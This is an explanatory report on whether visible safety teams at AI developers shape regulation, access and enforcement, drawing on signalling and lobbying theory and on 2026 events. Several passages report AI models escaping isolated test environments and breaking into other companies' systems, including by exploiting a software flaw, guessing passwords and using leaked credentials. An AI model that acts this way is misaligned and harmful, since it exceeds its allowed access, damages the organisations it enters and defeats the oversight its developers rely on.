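# Does visible internal safety staffing affect an AI developer's influence on regulation?

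## What safety staffing is and who writes AI rules

Companies that train advanced AI models employ people to find and reduce the models' risks. The companies also tell lawmakers about this work. No published study appears to have measured whether this staffing changes how officials treat an AI developer or what ends up in the law.

Suppose two AI companies ask a state senator for the same amendment to a safety bill, one that would give developers fifteen days instead of three to report a serious incident. One company has a large safety team that has kept its leaders for years. The other had a similar team until last month, when most of its members resigned. Both companies make the same argument. But the extra days help the public only if a company spends them investigating, and the senator cannot see inside either company, so she may take the intact team as some evidence that the first company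 would. She may also think that a well-staffed company needs the extra days least. Or staffing may never come up, because the lobbyist she meets is there to discuss the deadline.

### What safety staff do

Safety staff are employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of their company's AI systems. At frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, most of this work is alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, or security.

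Alignment research aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. According to *Research*, Anthropic's overview of its research teams, the Alignment team does this work and a separate Interpretability team studies how language models work internally. The company's Frontier Red Team examines what its models could do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems (a red team attacks its own side's systems to find weak points). Work on misuse safeguards is more closely tied to the product. When Anthropic announced its Safeguards Research Team, it listed model monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's rules) as topics. A larger Safeguards organisation builds the resulting mechanisms into the deployed system and maintains the policies for users. Security staff protect the model itself, especially its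 weights, the trained numbers a thief could use to run a copy.

OpenAI has grouped much of this under the name Preparedness. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, a job advertisement, describes a team that predicts what frontier systems will be able to do, keeps safeguards and security measures in step with those capabilities, and maintains the company's preparedness framework. The hire would write threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could happen, and help specialists estimate how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. The head of preparedness has wider powers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the duties of that post, advertised at a base salary of $550,000, included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release. For a legislator judging whether a safety team matters, this kind of authority may be more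 informative than the team's size.

The preparedness framework is OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a published document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company names a capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, and defines what level of it would be dangerous. It tests its models as they develop, and commits in advance to stronger safeguards or a delay if a model reaches that level. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its next model in early August 2026 after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a level the company called critical. A framework therefore depends on having staff to run the tests and someone senior enough to act on a bad result.

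Policy and lobbying staff do a different job from safety staff. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists Policy separately from Research and gives it the task of telling policymakers and civil society what the company sees at the frontier. Lobbyists also press for particular decisions. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter of 2026. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working that quarter for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

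The work of safety staff and policy staff overlaps. OpenAI wants its threat modeler to connect "technical, governance, and policy perspectives", and Anthropic's Societal Impacts researchers work closely with its Policy team. When a company briefs a legislator on what a new model can do, safety staff probably produced the findings and policy staff probably arranged the meeting. If the briefing persuades the legislator, it is hard to tell which group was responsible.

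### Size, stability and credibility

Visible safety staffing is what outsiders can learn about safety staff: their number, seniority, turnover, authority and published work. Its size, stability and credibility are separate properties. Size is the number of people, which outsiders mostly guess. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, used what she called a rough estimate. Stability means that the same people keep the same roles and powers. Credibility means that outsiders believe the team finds the problems that exist and the company acts on those findings.

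A company can lose one of these and keep the others. The Next Web, drawing on the Financial Times, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, so a headcount would not have shown the change. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The two accounts largely agree on who now does the work but disagree on whether a team still exists. An official reading the news would see instability either way. The Next Web also gave the case for the change, which is that a central team can end up filing warnings without anyone acting on them, and specialists who work beside the engineers may get more done.

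An AI company's credibility can fall even when its organisation chart stays the same. In the weeks before a serious breach in July 2026, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to the company's own technical report, which Axios summarised in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That same month, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade AI companies, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of evaluations and worked with external testers. Both judgements can be right, since a company may test widely and still fail to act on what its systems are doing. Officials who relied on only one of these documents would have judged the company very differently depending on which one they read.

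Some events are hard to classify because the facts are disputed. In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers reject that account. They told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that they had been pressing inside the company for AI designs that people can still monitor. Losing three people hardly changes the size of a team, and the effect on the team's credibility depends on whose account an observer believes.

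### Who makes the rules

The United States has no single AI regulator. Congress can pass national rules and can also override state laws on the same matter, which is called federal preemption. By early December 2026, lawmakers had not agreed on preemption or on the core of a frontier AI law, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Those majorities are too small to legislate alone, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029 (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*). A company therefore has to win over far fewer people to stop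 a federal bill than to pass one.

State legislatures have moved faster, and California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Wiblin lists the kinds of duty at stake as publishing safety plans and tests, obtaining independent evaluations, and reporting incidents. California has since added rules on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. National Law Review expects state laws to keep setting the baseline for compliance, since Democratic proposals in Congress mostly treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

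The White House can issue executive orders and strike agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord there on internal controls and outside audits. The Commerce Department employs the government's own AI safety researchers and licenses exports of advanced chips, and several proposals before Congress would give it a larger role in overseeing frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection law against companies of every kind, and in 2026 it sent formal demands for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, which also binds American companies that offer their models in the EU.

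### Access, the content of rules and leniency

A company could gain access, influence or standing with these bodies. Access means that officials hear the company, through meetings, invitations to testify or requests for advice. Influence is a stronger claim, and means a change in a rule or its enforcement that would not have happened without the company's effort or example. Standing is the degree to which officials trust a company and its statements, and it may bring access without any influence. For example, a legislator who trusts a safety team may invite its head to testify and then use the testimony to write a stricter law than the company wanted.

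Access is the easiest of these to observe, because hearings have witness lists and lobbyists must file disclosures. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that companies want friends in Washington "who will listen to their perspectives". Such records can show at most that officials listened. According to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), a declared expense does not establish that any public decision changed, and a disclosure entry may not show whether the company supported or opposed a given clause.

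A researcher looking for influence on the content of rules has to compare successive drafts of a bill with what the company asked for, then judge whether the changes would have happened anyway. A company can also influence rules by example, as when legislators write a practice it already follows into law. Leniency in enforcement is even harder to detect because it consists largely of things that don't happen. An agency may not open an investigation, or it may accept an explanation or settle for a smaller penalty. The senator's two companies might fare the same on the amendment but differently two years later, when one files a report late and an enforcement lawyer has to decide whether to believe its excuse.

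### Why cause is hard to show

Even if companies with strong safety teams got more from officials, the teams might not be the reason, because those companies also differ in many other ways. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and lost $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian-language digest of American press reports. The revenue gap is partly due to accounting, since Anthropic counts its sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI counts only its own share of some. Their customers differ too. Anthropic has built its position on programming tools for businesses. OpenAI also sells to businesses, but its mass consumer product, which has carried advertising since February 2026, may prompt different complaints to legislators.

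Lobbying budgets also vary. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*).

Differences in policy aims are the hardest to account for. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory testing of models by government agencies or licensed third parties. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release. If her committee writes such audits into a bill, Anthropic will look influential, but Cantwell may have already wanted them, and the company's safety team may have played no part in her decision.

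Official attention can also lead companies to hire safety staff. If a state requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, they will hire people to do that work. A company that expects a hostile hearing has a reason to recruit a respected researcher beforehand. In both cases, an observer would see safety hiring and official attention together, even though the attention came first.

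The cleanest evidence would come from a company whose safety team changed suddenly while everything else stayed the same. Conditions were not that stable in 2026, when four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during a test, its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing about 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, and announced on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test left it connected to the internet. On 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that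 its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it found in a public repository.

These incidents, rather than changes in safety staffing, could explain much of what officials did afterwards. OpenAI's Preparedness team was reorganised within weeks of the breach, so a lawmaker who became less favourable towards the company in August could have been reacting to either event. Advocates also cited both kinds of event together. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and allied organisations based their case for binding standards on the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a single sentence. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that House members gave the breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic as their reason for founding an AI safety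 caucus in November.

The incidents offer a partial test, because companies with quite different safety teams had similar accidents within a few months of each other. If staffing matters to officials, they should have treated those companies differently, after accounting for how serious each accident was. But in at least one case, Democratic committee leaders in the House made the same demand of five frontier developers, asking each to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

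## Why visible safety staff might raise or lower a company's influence

Economists and other social scientists have described five processes through which visible safety staff could affect a company's influence, although the House Democrats' identical demand may suggest that staffing counts for little. Four of the processes could help a company, but they come from research on job markets, lobbying, pollution and employment discrimination, so applying them to AI developers takes some inference. The fifth, backlash, could leave a company worse off for having hired safety staff and talked about them.

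### Costly signalling

Officials can see some of what a company spends, but not how careful it is. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies the same problem in hiring. An employer cannot tell which applicants are productive, so it sets wages by education. Even if education teaches nothing useful, the employer can still learn from it, provided that less productive people find it harder to get. In Spence's numerical example, a unit of education costs a less productive person 1 and a more productive person 0.5, and the higher wage is 1 more than the lower wage. Suppose the employer pays the higher wage only to people with at least 1.5 units. That much education would cost a less productive applicant 1.5 and a more productive one 0.75, so only the more productive applicant gains by getting it. Any threshold between one and two units sorts the two groups perfectly.

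Education in this example is a costly signal, an action that informs observers because the wrong type of person would find it too expensive to copy. In the case of safety staffing, the wrong type is a careless company.

The same reasoning applies to a safety team. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 safety staff cost $100 million a year. A careful company acts on what they find and recovers $60 million through fewer failures and easier hiring, so its net cost is $40 million. A careless company recovers nothing and loses another $30 million to unwanted delays, for a net cost of $130 million. If officials' trust is worth $80 million a year to either company, the careful one hires the team and gains $40 million. The careless one would lose $50 million, so it doesn't hire. An official who sees 100 safety staff can therefore correctly conclude that the company is careful.

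Now suppose that trust is worth $500 million, perhaps because a bill before the legislature could delay a major product. The careless company gains $370 million by hiring the same team of 100. Both companies therefore hire, and officials cannot use a team of that size to tell which one is careful. If costs rise in proportion to headcount, the careless company pays $1.3 million per person, so copying costs more than the trust is worth only when the team reaches about 385 people. The careful company could employ that many for a net $154 million and still benefit greatly. But the larger team separates the two companies only if officials withhold trust from a company with a smaller one, and they have no obvious way of knowing what size to require.

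This is a serious problem for very highly valued companies, because the cost of a safety team depends on its headcount, while the value of official trust grows with the business that a rule could help or harm. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $184 million a day, more than the careless company in the example loses on its team in a year. A better signal would cost more as the company grows. One such signal might be giving the head of safety the power to hold back a model, which could cost a developer months of sales if its models often fail their tests but little if they usually pass.

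Spence also described a stable outcome in which everybody acquires the signal and it "conveys no useful information". Nobody gives it up, because the employer would take its absence as proof of low ability. If frontier developers are in that position, having a safety team only keeps a company from looking reckless. Officials should then react more strongly when a company cuts its team than when it expands it. Spence noted, too, that if education raises productivity enough to be worthwhile on its own, everyone gets educated and the employer learns little. Similarly, a careless AI company might hire safety staff because business customers pay more for dependable models.

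Signalling may not matter much here. Spence wrote about markets with many signallers who appear too rarely to build a reputation. Frontier developers are few and deal with the same officials year after year, so officials can look at their records. Spence used "index" for an attribute that a person cannot change, and gave criminal and service records as possible examples. A break-in by a company's models is such an index. Once officials know about one, safety headcount may add little to what they believe. Staffing should matter more for dangers that have not yet caused a visible accident, because officials have no record to judge by. In those cases, though, they may also wait years to find out whether they judged the company correctly.

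### Supplying expertise

Safety staff may also be useful to officials for what they know, whatever their employment implies about the company. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) notes that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to change minds. It doesn't look much like buying votes either. Hall and Deardorff cite a study in which farm groups increased their donations by only $180 and $130 during debate on two farm bills. In research on trade policy, Serlin and You (2026) also consider an exchange of favours a poor fit with most evidence on how lobbying works.

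Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying subsidises work a legislator already wants to do. She cares about many issues but has too few staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can offer her analysis, advance notice of how colleagues will vote, and help with drafting. She still has to contribute her own time, so Hall and Deardorff compare the help to a matching grant, in which the donor gives more as the recipient spends more. Suppose a senator already wants AI companies to report serious incidents. A developer's safety staff offer to help define "serious", and she tells an assistant to set aside a farming bill and work with them. Their help advances the reporting bill and delays the farming bill without changing her views.

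A strong safety team makes this subsidy more valuable because its members know what tests can detect and how long an investigation takes. The team may also bring access that money cannot. Hall and Deardorff expect legislators to welcome like-minded groups that can offer neither votes nor donations, and they cite research in which such groups see their reputation for accuracy as an advantage. A company can hope for some of the same treatment if officials respect its researchers. But its help should increase only its allies' efforts, because opponents will not use it and undecided legislators have little reason to spend time on the issue. The best allies are committee leaders, who have more staff and more control over the agenda.

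The subsidy can extend to enforcement. Hall and Miler, who studied how legislators intervene in agencies' work, argue that lobbyists help individual members contest agency actions. Members of Congress rarely have time for such interventions. A developer under investigation could have its safety staff prepare a technical case that a friendly member could put to the agency.

All this assumes that officials can rely on what they hear. Lobbyists seldom lie outright because a lie can ruin them, according to Hall and Deardorff. But a company can still slant what it says towards the answer it prefers. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed adviser whose interests differ from the decision-maker's. They found that the adviser reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the advice can be more informative when their interests are closer.

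For example, suppose the best deadline for reporting an incident is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 days. Only the company knows the best deadline, and it always wants one three days longer. Officials cannot take an exact figure from the company at face value, because if they did, it would add three days. But they can believe a rougher report that the best deadline is under or over nine days, and they would then set the deadline at the middle of that range, 4.5 or 19.5 days. If the best deadline is exactly nine days, the company wants twelve, which is equally far from 4.5 and 19.5. It prefers 4.5 days if the best deadline is under nine and 19.5 if it is over, so it has no reason to misreport. If the company wanted 7.5 or more extra days, officials could not believe even the rougher report.

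A safety team can improve on this if it produces evidence that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models like Crawford and Sobel's from models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Unlike a safety researcher's opinion about the right deadline, a test that a government laboratory can rerun is close to verifiable disclosure, although the company still chooses which tests to share.

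Legislators can also get advice from executive agencies, congressional research staff and outside policy groups. As that advice improves, officials need a developer's general expertise less. The developer still knows more about its unreleased models and internal incidents, but outsiders find that information especially hard to check.

### Forestalling

People have to campaign for a law, and campaigns are expensive. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compare consumers entering politics to a firm entering a market. In both cases, entry is expensive and existing companies can deter it. Companies forestall a law by voluntarily adopting enough of what it would require that the rest is no longer worth a campaign.

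Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would raise safety from 0 to 10. Each unit of safety is worth 1 to campaigners, and a campaign costs them 4. If companies do nothing, campaigners gain 10 from the law, minus the 4 they spend, so they campaign and end up 6 ahead. If companies voluntarily reach 6, the law would add only 4, which is what the campaign costs, so campaigners have no reason to campaign. They end up with 6 either way, while the companies avoid having to provide the last four units. People who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign are worse off, because they get 6 units of safety instead of 10.

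A company can forestall a strict law without deceiving anyone, since its safety staff may do real work and the law may still be weaker because of it. The threat of a law has to come first, because a company that expects no campaign for one has nothing to forestall. If developers hire safety staff when a strict bill looks likely and the bill then fails, the hiring may have influenced the legislature even though the prospect of the bill prompted it.

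An accident quickly changes the calculation. Suppose a breach makes each unit of safety worth 2 to campaigners instead of 1. The four missing units are then worth 8, so campaigners will spend 4 to get them. Companies would have to reach level 8 to prevent the campaign. A safety team that was large enough to hold off a law before the accident could be too small afterward, even if no one had left.

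Competition between developers makes it even harder to forestall regulation. A law normally covers the whole industry, so one company's care does little to prevent it if rivals do nothing. If two companies of equal size share the market and one reaches 6 while the other stays at 0, average safety is 3, and a law is worth 7 to campaigners. Each company would prefer that the other exercise the restraint that keeps regulation away. In experiments on environmental programmes, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found the strongest effect when every company in an industry joined. Campaigners also have to believe that the voluntary effort will last. A company can dissolve a safety team more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, so a history of reorganisations should make voluntary action less persuasive.

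### Symbolic compliance

Campaigners in the example can measure safety, but in practice campaigners mostly see teams, job titles and published policies. Such structures are symbolic compliance when they appear to control a risk, whether or not they reduce it.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, describe how structures of this kind can change what a law means in practice. They call the process legal endogeneity, because the organisations subject to a law help to create its meaning. American employers adopted grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, and people inside those organisations came to see the procedures as signs of fair treatment. Lawyers and judges gradually came to agree, until judges inferred from the mere presence of a procedure that an employer had not discriminated. In a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman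 and her colleagues found that judges became more deferential over time. Deference was most likely when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

It is hard for outsiders to see how careful a company is. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that frontier safety frameworks have become a recognised best practice, but that it is often unclear whether companies follow them. Suppose a legislature requires every developer to have an "adequate" framework and doesn't define the word. Developers point to their existing document, their head of safety and their review committee. The regulator has few staff, so it checks only that these exist. After some years, "adequate" means whatever the largest companies were already doing. Those companies have shaped the rule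 without asking for an amendment, and enforcement is lenient because the regulator looks for things they already have.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for harm) when customers misuse their models. Ball argues that oversight should cover the whole company, including its internal processes, because models change too quickly to be regulated individually. A safety team could therefore help a company obtain the liability protection.

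Such a scheme need not be symbolic. Ball wants certifiers to confirm that a developer has met a heightened standard of care, and he includes safeguards against certifiers that compete by being lenient. Under the proposal for third-party reviews, reviewers would similarly assess whether a company follows its framework. A team that nobody listens to should fail such an inspection, but it could easily pass one that checks only documents and job titles.

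Employment law may also be a poor guide to AI. The deference that Edelman and her co-authors measured developed over more than three decades, while frontier AI laws are new. Officials can test some properties of a model directly, and they can investigate when a model breaks into another company's systems, so they have little reason to rely on an organisation chart. Symbolic compliance is more likely on matters outsiders cannot test, such as whether managers take internal warnings seriously.

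### Regulatory capture and backlash

Deference to a company's own structures can be one route to regulatory capture, in which rules or enforcement come to serve the regulated companies rather than the public. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the standard theory to technology. A favourable rule brings large benefits to a few companies, so they have reason to organise. Its costs are spread across millions of people, none of whom loses enough to fight it. The economist Mancur Olson set out this reasoning in 1965, and in 1971 the economist George Stigler concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Dickinson adds that agencies without enough expertise have to turn to the industry for guidance, and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

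Safety staffing could lead to a form of regulatory capture in which a company supports rules that burden its competitors more than itself. If each safety employee cost a hypothetical $1 million a year, a law requiring every developer to have 100 of them would add nothing to the costs of a company that already did, but it would cost a new competitor $100 million a year. The established company would profit even if it supported the law because it believed in safety. Officials cannot easily tell a sincere warning from a self-serving one, because both lead to the same request.

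Officials who find this theory persuasive may hear any warning about AI as a bid for protection from competitors. The companies that warn most could then lose credibility, and so could the rules they asked for. But this suspicion is about what a company asks for, which its policy staff decide. A company could employ hundreds of safety researchers and never ask for a law, or it could ask for one that exempts small developers. Suspicion of capture may also benefit industry. Dickinson proposes writing few new rules and relying mostly on the general law that courts already apply, which would suit a developer that wants fewer duties.

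Safety staff can create trouble for their employer more directly, because they know what it was told about a risk and how it responded. If they resign or testify, officials hear from someone with inside knowledge and no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. A bigger team means more potential witnesses. If each of 100 employees independently had a 1 percent chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one would speak out would be about 63 percent.

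Safety claims also create legal exposure. If a company announces that it tests every model for a certain danger, investigators can compare that statement with its records. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, and a company that promised nothing has no such claim to defend. A safety team's normal work also produces internal warnings, which can help people who sue the company show that it knew about a risk.

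A developer without safety staff would be no safer from backlash. It would have fewer hostile witnesses, but it would face a simple charge of neglect. Testimony and lawsuits should also do the most damage to a company that ignored its staff, so backlash can make a safety team a more reliable signal. In the earlier example, trust was worth $500 million and the careless company gained $370 million by hiring a team for show. It would not hire if it expected dissent and litigation to cost it more than that. The careful company would still hire as long as it expected to lose less than $460 million this way. If both conditions held, officials could again treat a team of 100 as evidence that a company was careful.

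### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and a single event may fit more than one. If developers expand their safety teams and a bill becomes weaker, officials may have come to trust those companies, or campaigners may have lost interest. Looking at who benefits can help distinguish these explanations. Trust should help only the companies that hired safety staff, whereas the failure of a bill helps every developer, including those with no safety team. Expertise should work mainly through legislators who already agreed with the company, and symbolic compliance should grow stronger as a law ages.

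| Mechanism | Access | Content of rules | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly signalling | Officials listen more to companies whose staffing a careless rival could not afford to copy. | Officials grant those companies more flexibility. The effect disappears if every company hires. | Agencies give those companies the benefit of the doubt until an accident provides better evidence. |
| Supply of expertise | Access improves, mainly to legislators who share the company's aims. | Allies do more work on bills they already favoured and use the company's technical detail. | Friendly legislators use the company's analysis to challenge agency decisions. |
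| Forestalling | No clear change. | A law fails or becomes weaker, and all developers benefit. | Agencies have fewer rules to enforce. |
| Symbolic compliance | Little direct change. | Vague duties come to mean what large companies already do. | Regulators and courts accept teams and documents as proof of compliance. |
| Backlash | Officials still hear the company, but more often as a target of criticism. They also hear its former staff. | Some officials want stricter rules, and others reject the rules that the company requested. | Investigators and litigants use the company's safety claims and internal warnings against it. |

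## What outsiders can see of AI companies' safety staffing

Most of these mechanisms work only if officials can see a company's safety staff, or at least some sign of how much the company relies on them. Frontier developers are reluctant to give even a headcount. When the Bloomberg columnist Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for figures, they declined, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to work out the numbers from public sources.

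### An outside count

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online material. According to Olson's March 2026 column, which Mint republished, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on AI safety at the four companies, about 3.4 percent of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of them, and the other three companies had 254 in total.

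The firm's broad count included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Some of these people are hard to describe as full-time employees. If they made up a fifth of the total, excluding them would leave about 298, or 2.7 percent. But the search probably also missed people, as Olson acknowledged, because a full-time alignment researcher's public profile may not mention that work. If Glass.ai found only half the real safety staff, the share would be 6.8 percent.

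OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures. xAI did not respond. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", which is similar to the argument for OpenAI's breakup of its Preparedness team. But spreading safety work across teams makes the staff harder for outsiders to count. The companies could have given Olson a number and a definition. They didn't, which is a reason to give their objection less weight, though the estimates could still be wrong.

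The definition of safety staff can affect a count more than the method used to find them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most definitions of safety work include protecting model weights from theft. They probably don't include keeping the service from crashing, and privacy could go either way. Depending on how many of the 150 count, Anthropic's total could be anywhere from 119 to 269. By the end of November, the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others. If "dozens" means at least 24, the widest definition gives Anthropic at least 393 safety staff, which is more than Glass.ai found at all four companies in March. This sum assumes that nobody left and that the groups don't overlap. Still, a lobbyist and a critic could each defend figures that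 differ by a factor of three.

Outsiders could learn little about what the staff achieve, even from an exact headcount. Olson notes that a core team of roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, for which its chief executive won a Nobel Prize.

### Transfers of staff and computing power

Outsiders can see announced transfers more easily than headcounts, and it can be informative to know where the staff came from. The dozens of people Anthropic moved first came mainly from teams that train and run its models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and the next group includes some senior technical leaders. A rich company can hire 100 new safety researchers by spending money, but moving 100 people off its next model also makes it lose time to competitors, which a careless company would be less willing to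 do.

However, the company can reverse such a transfer more quietly than it announced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's recent measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". He describes one of them, a 14-day wait, as an experiment, so an official who treated it as a lasting commitment would be reading too much into it. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model sooner, once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

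Amodei also gives a reason to think visible safety work is less of a sacrifice for Anthropic than it appears. He writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Competitors then become more interested in the practice. This may be good for safety across the industry, but it makes the practice a weaker sign that a company cares about safety, because a careless company would want the same recruits.

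OpenAI has talked more about computing power than about people. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published on 18 August 2026, sets out plans to secure its research environments, monitor its models more closely and do more alignment research. In an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment and monitoring. According to the OpenAI post, monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference (running the model) being monitored. OpenAI required this monitoring whenever its most capable models used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation.

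OpenAI's monitoring overhead is a fifth of the computing power used by the runs it monitors, not a fifth of the company's total. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, pointed out that it isn't even a fifth of OpenAI's internal inference. If monitored runs used half of OpenAI's total compute, the overhead would be 10 percent of the total, and if they used a quarter, it would be 5 percent. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual share without knowing how much OpenAI monitors.

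The company also said that it "incurred great cost" in upgrading its safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told the magazine that the computing power for one related task, investigating the Hugging Face breach, probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher figure is about 0.15 percent of OpenAI's revenue in the following quarter. Delaying its models may have cost the company far more, but nobody outside it can calculate that amount.

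OpenAI's earlier promise about compute is a reason for caution. In 2023 it said it would devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research under a new Superalignment team. After the team's leaders had left, Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received it. One of those leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five people familiar with the team's work supported his account. Only insiders knew the company wasn't keeping the promise during the months when it might have impressed a legislator.

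### Delays and the authority to stop a model

A safety team has real authority if it can delay a model the company wants to release. Anthropic's team appears to have done so in February 2025, when staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg, reports that he ordered more tests even though competitors were about to release models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the testers concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it. This is fairly good evidence of authority, but the public learned of it from a journalist, and officials wouldn't have known about it when the model came out.

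The delays of 2026 were longer and much more public. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work hadn't progressed enough by then.

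A delay can mean that a company is careful or that its models have problems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the events of August as a reversal of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reputations. OpenAI slowed down, while Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious in public, said that its own models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic may have had safer models or been less willing to stop. Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi quotes, considered OpenAI's pause plain self-interest, since no company wants to train models that keep breaking out of their test environments. That explanation fits Anthropic's November delay less well, because Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it, though outsiders mostly have to take his word for this.

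Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for the delay. Heath had written in August that a pause like OpenAI's would probably cause a strong market reaction at a listed company. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Other news may have moved the price, but if investors did welcome the delay, it was a weaker signal of care than six weeks of lost training would suggest.

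Officials can also ask who inside a company can block its plans. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use and then to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has a firmer rule for emergencies. When monitoring raises its most serious alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

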